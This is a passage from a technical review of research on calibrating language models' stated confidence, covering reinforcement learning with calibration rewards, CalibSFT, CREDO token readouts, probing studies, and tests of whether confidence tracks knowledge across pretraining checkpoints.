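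Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on factual questions. Their reward was $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is RLCR's formula multiplied out. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 34.5% to 35.8%, while average confidence fell from 87% to 40%. Reported ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. (The starting value looks too low, since average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.52.)

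Most of that fall in ECE came from lower confidence, but the model also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Before training, it stated about 9 points more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Afterwards the difference was between 16 and 36 points, depending on the dataset. Its Brier score of 0.166 is also well below the 0.230 it would have gotten by always stating its overall accuracy.

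After training, confidence still varied less between datasets than accuracy did. Accuracy was 14% on MuSiQue and 68% on TriviaQA, while the published average confidence for right and wrong answers implies an overall mean of about 23% on MuSiQue and 48% on TriviaQA. The model had been overconfident on TriviaQA before training, and was underconfident by about 20 points afterward.

### Why rarely stated values are rarely learned

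Wang and colleagues blame the confidence prior. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the confidence values it writes. If it states 30% on one answer in fifty, then 85% of the time a group of eight samples will not include that value, and the update can't reinforce it. In their runs without the remedy described below, the model stated fewer than 5.3 distinct values per question, on average, across eight answers.

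Their proof makes this precise. Fix the question, the reasoning and the answer, and let the answer have a chance $p$ of being right. Suppose the model can state any of the values $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and chooses $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. The expected reward for the confidence figure is

$$u_i = -\big[p(1-p) + (c_i - p)^2\big],$$

and $J = \sum_i \pi_i u_i$ is its average. The network gives each value a score $\eta_i$, called a logit, which determines its probability. Then

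$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J), \qquad \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}\right| \le \pi_i\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the best and worst $u_i$ and is at most 1. The push toward a value is thus proportional to how often the model already states it. If one value has probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the sizes of all the pushes together add up to at most $2\varepsilon\Delta$.

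For example, suppose $p = 0.3$ and the model chooses between stating 0.9 and stating 0.3. If it is equally likely to state either, the gradient on the logit for 0.3 is 0.09. If it states 0.9 98% of the time, the gradient is 0.007, about thirteen times smaller, even though the difference in expected reward between the two statements is the same.

The prior also limits how good the Brier score can get. If the model never states a value within $\delta$ of $p$, its expected squared error is at least $p(1-p) + \delta^2$. For example, if $p = 0.3$ and the model never states a confidence below 0.8, its expected error is at least 0.46, compared with 0.21 for stating 0.3.

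The bound implies that learning is slow but not impossible. It assumes each logit can be adjusted separately, but in a real network the confidence values share weights, so learning to state 0.7 more often on hard questions might also make 0.6 more likely. The proof also treats GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards as a fixed scale. Bereket and Leskovec found that this division caused overconfidence under another proper scoring rule, so the prior may not be the only reason confidence stays high.

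### Broadening the prior first

The remedy in Wang and colleagues' paper, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and an answer key shows what share $q$ it got right.
2. Each response gets the confidence target $0.5q + 0.5z$, which replaces the number the model wrote. If 10 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.10.
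3. The researchers select the same number of responses for each of 100 target values. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model trains on the confidence figure in every selected response, but on the reasoning and answer only where the answer is right.

The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of general reasoning and factual knowledge.

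| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, general | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

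Wang and colleagues tried five reinforcement learning methods, and starting from CalibSFT improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all of them in both groups of benchmarks. They repeated the RLCR and DCPO runs with three random seeds and found the same improvement. ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark.

CalibSFT on its own produced a lower AUROC on the general benchmarks than the untrained model had. It also raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306 on GSM8K, where the model solves about 95% of the problems. The fine-tuning data spread confidence evenly from 0 to 1, which probably made the model too doubtful on easy questions. RLCR then lowered ECE on GSM8K to 0.028.

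After the combined training, the model also used far more of the confidence scale. On mathematics, its three most common confidence values accounted for 21% of its responses, compared with 68% after RLCR alone. Across the eight mathematics benchmarks, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96. On MinervaMath, ECE fell from 0.231 to 0.120.

These results fit the explanation based on the prior, but don't prove it. CalibSFT also gives the model extra training against an answer key, with more than 1.8 million sampled responses to choose from, and that might help even if exploration were not the problem. Even after CalibSFT, the model is severely overconfident on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions it gets right about a quarter of the time. ECE there fell from 0.561 to 0.363.

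### Reading confidence from two tokens

Another approach is to avoid sampled numbers altogether. In CREDO (Confidence Readout), Fan and colleagues add two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the model reaches a slot for one of these tokens, and its confidence is their relative probability:

$$c = \frac{\pi(\text{high})}{\pi(\text{high}) + \pi(\text{low})}.$$

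This removes the noise from sampling. If a model states 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half when 0.7 would be right, the randomness alone adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score. More importantly, $c$ changes smoothly with the model's weights, so training can move it directly toward a target without first sampling a better number. The target is the same blend that DCPO uses.

CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve accuracy. Within each group, it gives more weight in the update to answers whose outcome differs most from that confidence, such as confident mistakes and correct answers given with low confidence. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1% on mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% on code.

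The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, from one training run per method. Two rows are variants that help show where the gains come from.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, stated number | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.179 | 0.820 |
| RLCR, stated number | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.837 |
| Two tokens, trained only through the reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.252 | 0.869 |
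| GRPO with a separately trained confidence output | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.111 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.933 |

Using the two tokens without training confidence directly gave worse calibration than having the model state a number, so the tokens themselves aren't the main source of the improvement. A plain GRPO model with an extra output trained to predict whether each answer was right came close to CREDO on calibration. Most of the calibration gain therefore seems to come from training confidence directly against outside labels. CREDO's advantage over that GRPO model is clearer in accuracy.

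The finer scale is useful when a system should answer only if its confidence is above a chosen cut-off. On mathematics, CREDO's confidence allowed 372 cut-offs and RLCR's only 15. Among the half of answers with the highest confidence, CREDO got 98.6% right and RLCR 95.2%. CREDO was also better calibrated in a domain it had not been trained on. After training on code, its ECE on mathematics was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR.

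CREDO's confidence does not appear in the text, so outside developers can't read it from a service that hides token probabilities.

### What training changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues conclude that their training mostly taught the model to report something it already represented, rather than giving it a new ability to judge its answers. They used a *logit lens*, which converts a layer's internal activations into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. In the original Llama model, the confidence digit ended high for both right and wrong answers. After training, it moved toward low values in the late layers for many wrong answers. Part of this contrast is guaranteed by the grouping, because the group that moved consists of wrong answers with low stated confidence.

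They also compared the original and trained models using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs internally. A CKA of 1 means the arrangements match. At the confidence digit, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to insert a warning marker at doubtful steps in its reasoning. The two copies' weights changed by similar amounts and in similar places, but the internal arrangements in the marker copy's late layers diverged steadily from the original's.

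In another test, Guo and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at individual positions in the response. Replacing it at random points in the reasoning changed the output much more than replacing it at the confidence digit, which had almost no effect. The information behind the confidence number therefore seems to build up over the reasoning. They treat this test as suggestive because it changes only one position at a time. A CKA close to 1 also can't show that the original model already represented its chance of being right.

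Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for that information inside Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had no confidence training. They fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict how often the model would solve each question in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a 0.80 correlation with actual accuracy, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state. The two probes' weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

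A low cosine alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore compared groups of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random groups. But finding the directions instead by subtracting average activations for low values from those for high values gave a cosine of up to 0.26. The separation is probably real but less complete than the first figure suggests.

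When the prompt asked for both confidence and a solution, the cosine dropped as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances of success. Their design doesn't support that explanation well, because the prompt asked for the confidence first and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

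They also showed that adding the confidence direction to the activations raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it. They then chose the strength for each question so that the stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The researchers used labelled data to fit the probe and then forced the output to match its prediction, which they could have printed directly, so these results don't mean that the models had learned to use their own estimates.

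The two studies make it plausible that a reward for accurate confidence teaches a model to use information it already has. Neither tested this directly, since Miao and Ungar didn't train the models and Guo and colleagues didn't measure the angle between the two directions. Fitting both probes at several checkpoints of an RLCR run would test it. If training connects stated confidence to the model's internal estimate, the two directions should move closer together as AUROC rises. If the model is only lowering its average confidence, ECE could fall without the directions moving closer.

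## Questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong

Successive checkpoints of a model mostly answer the same questions correctly. The model learns common facts early and usually retains them, and it never learns some obscure ones. Confidence scores that stopped changing early in training can therefore still match a later checkpoint's accuracy fairly well, and they can produce a misleadingly good AUROC as easily as a misleadingly good ECE.

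In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model's confidence changes when its knowledge does. Their goal, which they call *persistent calibration*, is for a method of estimating confidence to stay calibrated as the model learns and forgets, without new labels each time. They test this using only the questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another doesn't.

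### Why old confidence figures still look good

Suppose an early checkpoint answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, with 90% confidence in each of those answers and 20% in each of the other 40. A later checkpoint answers 70 correctly, having gained 12 questions and lost 2. If a researcher scores the later checkpoint's answers using the early checkpoint's confidence, AUROC is 0.88. This value indicates good discrimination even though none of the confidence figures came from the later checkpoint. The figures are wrong for all 14 questions whose correctness changed, with 20% confidence on the 12 gained and 90% on the 2 lost.

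Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on real checkpoints as a control they call *copy*. On the trivia set TriviaQA, confidence copied from an old checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, while the best methods in the study reached only about 0.90. So most of what looks like knowledge of the current checkpoint's limits is available from the old one.

### The knowledge contrast set

A *knowledge contrast set* contains the questions that exactly one of two checkpoints answers correctly. For example, between 40% of the way through pre-training and the end, Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on 4,960 TriviaQA questions rose from 59.5% to 65.6%. The final checkpoint corrected 527 of the earlier checkpoint's wrong answers but missed 226 questions that the earlier one got right, so the contrast set contains 753 questions.

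Both checkpoints answer the same question, so a method that bases confidence only on the question's topic or difficulty gives both answers the same confidence and can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Copied confidence therefore scores exactly 0.5 on these questions.

The simplest score asks which answer got the higher confidence. If $p_i^+$ is the confidence in the right answer to question $i$ and $p_i^-$ the confidence in the wrong one, then over $n$ questions

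$$\Delta_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sgn}(p_i^+ - p_i^-),$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a tie. Without ties, a score of 0.4 means that the right answer had the higher confidence on 70% of questions. A companion measure, $\Delta$, averages the differences themselves instead of their signs.

Always trusting the later checkpoint would also score 0.4 on the Olmo example, since (527 − 226)/753 is 0.40. To remove this advantage, Wang and colleagues compute the score separately for gained and lost questions and average the two:

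$$\Delta_0^b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_0^{\text{gained}} + \Delta_0^{\text{lost}}\big).$$

Always trusting the later checkpoint scores 1 on gained questions and −1 on lost ones, so its balanced score is 0.

### Adjusting confidence for the selection

AUROC, ECE and the Brier score need one more step, because choosing questions by their outcomes distorts calibration. Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and both state 80%. They are perfectly calibrated, but on the contrast set each is right only half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore convert the two confidences, $p_1$ and $p_2$, into the chance that the first answer is the right one, given that exactly one is:

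$$p_1' = \frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}.$$

With confidences of 0.6 and 0.8, the two products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the adjusted figures are 0.27 and 0.73. Two equal confidences both become 0.5.

The formula treats the checkpoints' successes as independent, but they aren't, because a later checkpoint keeps most of an earlier one's answers. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters little when the two answers differ. When they replaced the formula with a function fitted to the test data, the trained-on-the-spot adapters described below still performed better. The independence assumption doesn't affect the sign-based scores, since the adjustment never changes which confidence is higher.

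A contrast set probably also contains questions on which the model neither learned nor forgot anything. The last two checkpoints of Marin 8B scored 76.1% and 76.5% on TriviaQA, yet they differed on 147 questions. If two candidate answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model gives. A well-calibrated model should be about equally unsure at both checkpoints, so even an ideal method would not score perfectly.

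### Three ways of estimating confidence

The study uses Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, whose developers publish checkpoints from pre-training. For the Olmo models, a confidence method could be trained on the checkpoints at 10%, 20% and 30% of pre-training, and was tested on those at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. Marin has six checkpoints, the first three for training and the last three for testing. TriviaQA and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* each supply about 5,000 questions for training and 5,000 for testing.

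Wang and colleagues compared these methods:

- **Agreement among the model's own answers.** They search for ten likely answers, group those with the same meaning and use the total probability of the top group. This needs no training.
- **Adapters trained on earlier checkpoints.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while the model's own weights stay fixed. With it, the model rates a candidate answer from 0 to 9, and the confidence is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities.
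- **Oracle adapters.** These are the same, but trained on the later checkpoints, with labels for their answers. They give an idea of how much the other methods could improve.

The main experiments did not include the most direct method, asking a checkpoint for its confidence without extra training, because it worked poorly in early experiments. Models usually need instruction training before they can answer such a request. The results therefore don't show whether a chatbot's stated confidence keeps up with what it learns.

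### Good scores overall, weaker ones where knowledge changed

Each cell below gives AUROC on the full set, then on the contrast set.

| Model and questions | Always trust the later checkpoint | Agreement | Earlier-checkpoint adapter | Oracle adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.530 / 0.627 | 0.884 / 0.733 | 0.880 / 0.748 | 0.890 / 0.795 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.547 / 0.783 | 0.897 / 0.823 | 0.834 / 0.806 | 0.901 / 0.840 |
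| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.548 / 0.712 | 0.903 / 0.808 | 0.860 / 0.688 | 0.898 / 0.827 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.540 / 0.633 | 0.873 / 0.741 | 0.871 / 0.821 | 0.888 / 0.855 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.549 / 0.735 | 0.886 / 0.760 | 0.834 / 0.759 | 0.890 / 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.549 / 0.653 | 0.893 / 0.754 | 0.860 / 0.757 | 0.894 / 0.840 |

For Marin on Jeopardy, agreement and the oracle adapter score almost the same on the full set (0.886 and 0.890), but agreement scores much lower on the contrast set (0.760 and 0.825). A developer who looked only at the full set would think the methods interchangeable. Recalibrating the agreement scores didn't help on the contrast set. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, it cut full-set ECE from 0.069 to below 0.02 but only raised contrast-set AUROC from 0.733 to 0.734.

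The left-hand column shows the baseline of always trusting the later checkpoint. On TriviaQA, this rule gives a contrast-set AUROC of 0.783 for Marin, so agreement, at 0.823, improves on it by only 0.040. For Olmo 3 32B, the earlier-checkpoint adapter did worse than this rule.

On the balanced score, agreement scores between 0.26 and 0.36, and the oracle adapters score between 0.35 and 0.51. Even the best score, 0.51, corresponds to picking the right answer about three times in four.

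Confidence seems to be a worse guide to the right answer on lost questions than on gained ones. The plain and balanced scores for agreement on Marin's TriviaQA answers (0.482 and 0.263) imply that the right answer had the higher confidence on about 83% of gained questions but only 44% of lost ones, so when Marin replaced a right answer with a wrong one, it was usually more confident in the wrong one. This difference is smaller for Olmo 3 7B. Marin's figures also rest on less evidence than appears from the table, because the study excludes contrast sets with fewer than 500 questions, which leaves one Marin checkpoint compared with two later ones that are nearly the same.

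The oracle's advantage mostly disappeared on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that no adapter was trained on. For Olmo 3 7B, contrast-set AUROC was 0.691 with the oracle adapter trained on TriviaQA and 0.680 with the earlier-checkpoint adapter. With the Marin oracle adapter trained on Jeopardy, it was only 0.539.

### An older checkpoint can grade a newer one's answers

In a contrast set, two checkpoints give different answers to the same question, and one answer is true. Anyone who knows the fact can pick the true answer without knowing anything about the checkpoints. Wang and colleagues control for this with a *surrogate*, an earlier checkpoint that rates the later checkpoints' answers. To show that confidence reflects what a later checkpoint has learned, a method should do better when that checkpoint rates its own answers than when the surrogate rates them.

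Agreement beat its surrogate on contrast-set AUROC in five of six cases, and the earlier-checkpoint adapters did so in three. Marin on Jeopardy again gave the oddest result. With an adapter, the older checkpoint scored 0.843 on the newer checkpoints' answers. The newer checkpoints scored 0.759 on their own answers with the same adapter and 0.825 with the oracle adapter, so the oracle adapter's score is not an upper bound.

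Wang and colleagues suggest that the surrogate works like a third voter. Different checkpoints tend to make different mistakes, so an older checkpoint that would have answered wrongly may still rate the true answer above another checkpoint's error. The older checkpoint also wasn't much weaker in this case, as the last of Marin's training checkpoints got 81.0% of the Jeopardy questions right, against 80.4% for the first of its test checkpoints.

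The contrast set is limited as evidence of self-knowledge because it rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but not ordinary knowledge of the world. A stricter version would ask for confidence before the answer, as P(IK) does. An outside judge that saw only the question, and didn't know which checkpoint it was judging, would have to give both checkpoints the same confidence and would score 0.5. After balancing gained and lost questions, any higher score would have to come from the checkpoints themselves.

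### Training on several checkpoints at once

An adapter trained on one checkpoint may rely on features of that checkpoint's activations that later disappear. Training one adapter on several checkpoints should favour features that last. With oracle training on Olmo 3 7B, a shared adapter had a contrast-set AUROC of 0.795 on TriviaQA and 0.855 on Jeopardy, compared with 0.778 and 0.826 for separate adapters with the same total amount of data.

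Training on several checkpoints' weights seems to matter more than training on more answers. On Jeopardy, the shared adapter had a balanced score of 0.517 when it trained on several checkpoints' weights but only one checkpoint's answers. Separate adapters for each checkpoint, trained on all the checkpoints' answers, scored 0.506, the same as the full method. Separate adapters trained only on their own checkpoint's answers scored 0.471.

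For adapters trained on Marin's earlier checkpoints, adding more training checkpoints raised contrast-set AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.642 to 0.806. This is one of the largest gains in the study, but it needs more caution because the balanced score barely changed, from 0.221 to 0.227. The published figures imply that the adapter's success rate rose from about 60% to 82% on gained questions and fell from about 62% to 41% on lost ones. The adapter had mostly become more confident in later checkpoints regardless of the question. On Jeopardy, the balanced score did improve, from 0.240 to 0.397.

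### Adapters carry forward better than backward

Wang and colleagues also moved adapters between checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and measured AUROC on the full TriviaQA test set.

| Adapter trained at | Tested at 10% of pre-training | Tested at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| 100% | 0.671 | 0.885 |

The early adapter works almost as well on the final model as an adapter trained on that model, although the two checkpoints' weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.37. The late adapter works poorly on the early checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that features tend to persist once a network has developed them. An early adapter can use only features that already exist, so the final model is likely to have them too, but a late adapter may depend on features that the early checkpoint lacks.

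Training ten adapters with different random seeds at each checkpoint gave some support for this. The resulting internal states varied more at later checkpoints, as one would expect if there were more features to choose from. However, the transfer results come from a single seed and from full sets, where copied confidence already does well.

In another experiment, researchers deliberately tried to break the transfer by training one adapter on two checkpoints, with true labels for the earlier one and coin-flip labels for the later one. AUROC generally collapsed on the later checkpoint without falling on the earlier one. An adapter that scores well at one checkpoint can therefore be useless at another. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, which doesn't encourage it.

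### Could another model do as well?

If confidence mostly reflects which questions are hard and which answers are true, another model should be able to estimate it equally well. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training models to predict whether they or other models would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Without seeing the answer, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

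Those two figures are weak evidence, because Llama got about 78.3% of the questions right and a predictor that always guessed "right" would have matched them. AUROC is more informative and supports the same conclusion. Llama scored 0.747 and Qwen 0.753 at predicting Llama's success. Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting Qwen's success (0.763 and 0.732). When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did (0.875 and 0.788), apparently because Qwen had learned more of the facts.

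Xiao and colleagues then trained one Qwen3-8B model on the correctness records of eight models to make a *generalized correctness model* (GCM). It predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record. They conclude that estimating confidence is a skill learned from many models' records, with little need for introspection.

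Wang and colleagues tested a GCM on their contrast sets. It performed about as well as the oracle adapters on Olmo 3 7B, but on Marin and the larger Olmo its AUROCs were 0.70 to 0.76, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the adapters. The GCM's underlying model answered fewer of the larger models' contrast questions correctly. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed outside judge can't keep up with a model that keeps improving.

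The argument is reasonable, but AUROC overstates the gap. The GCM was given only a question and an answer, so it couldn't use information about which checkpoint came later, as an oracle adapter can. On the balanced score, it scored 0.05 to 0.11 lower for the larger models. It also predicted which answer was right better than the checkpoints' own agreement did in five of the six cases.

### Looking only where models disagree

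In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to look for knowledge that only the model itself has. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained linear probes to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using its internal activations on the question before any answer. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activations. Because the activations come before any answer, these probes can't rely on the other model recognizing a given answer as correct.

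On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe could predict one model's success from another's activations. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed.

On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave a higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, closing about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. When the comparison also included a 32-billion-parameter model, the lead for the original three models was only 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. This lead was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a particular memory. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

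Using only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because anything it picks up about its own model's success predicts the opposite of the other model's result. The small lead for a model's own activations on factual questions is still evidence that activations contain something specific to each model, but it overstates their advantage on questions in general. The lack of a lead in mathematics is more convincing because this selection favors a model's own activations.

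The difference between subjects also affects how far the checkpoint results generalize. Wang and colleagues tested short factual answers during pre-training, the setting where a private signal is most likely. Reinforcement learning usually trains models on mathematics or code, and it may change how reliably a model solves problems more than it changes which facts the model knows.

### The wider dispute over privileged access

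The usual test for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), which defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that training data alone could not supply. Researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour, and train a second model on the same records to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, it must be using information the second lacks. *Looking Inward* reported evidence of this in frontier models, though not on tasks that required reasoning over long outputs.

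Later results conflict. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured history and found a correlation of 0.19 between their predicted and actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 when an outside model made the predictions from the same history. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger.

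These studies measure different things, and most don't concern confidence. On balance, the evidence suggests that models have at most a little private information that helps predict whether their answers are correct. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) likewise concludes that clues in the questions account for much of the apparent self-awareness in earlier work.

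Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access isn't enough to establish introspection. Every computation in a model uses its internal states, even deciding whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They require evidence that the model represents something about its own states, such as the fact that it guessed. A model can state its confidence without meeting this condition, by judging how plausible its answer is in the same way it would judge anyone else's.

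Reading confidence from a model's activations doesn't reliably show whether its answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where a model firmly misjudged its own answer. In these cases, probes trained to detect correct answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Such a probe mostly detects what the model believes, so it would not help on a question where the model has confidently replaced a true answer with a false one.

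### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

One result gives some reason to expect that self-reports can stay accurate as a model changes during training, without new labels. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if, for example, the hint were removed from a multiple-choice question. The labels described the model before training and stayed fixed. A penalty kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, but they still drifted.

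When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model described its new behaviour in 79% of cases for hinted questions, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

Guo and colleagues think the effect appears only if the labels stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. When they corrupted labels during training, the effect appeared if at least 70% still matched and vanished at 60%. But labels taken from Llama also worked, although the two models' original labels agreed on only 53% of examples, so a simple threshold can't be the whole explanation. They also report evidence against it from varying the learning rate.

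The effect extended to behaviour the model acquired during the same training. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without explanations, and it then explained its behaviour on them with 90.5% accuracy.

Confidence may be harder to couple in this way. A model can predict what it would answer without the hint by working out that answer, but whether the answer is correct depends on facts outside the model. In a related case, Wei and colleagues got worse results when they used fixed labels, rewarding refusals on questions the initial model didn't know.

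The training set-ups also differ. Guo and colleagues trained explanations while the model's behaviour was changing, whereas Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on early checkpoints and attached it, unchanged, to later ones. One could combine the two by mixing confidence labels from early checkpoints into continued pre-training, then testing on the questions the model starts getting right and those it starts getting wrong. The second group would be the harder test, because the model's confidence on those questions has to fall while the rest of its knowledge improves.
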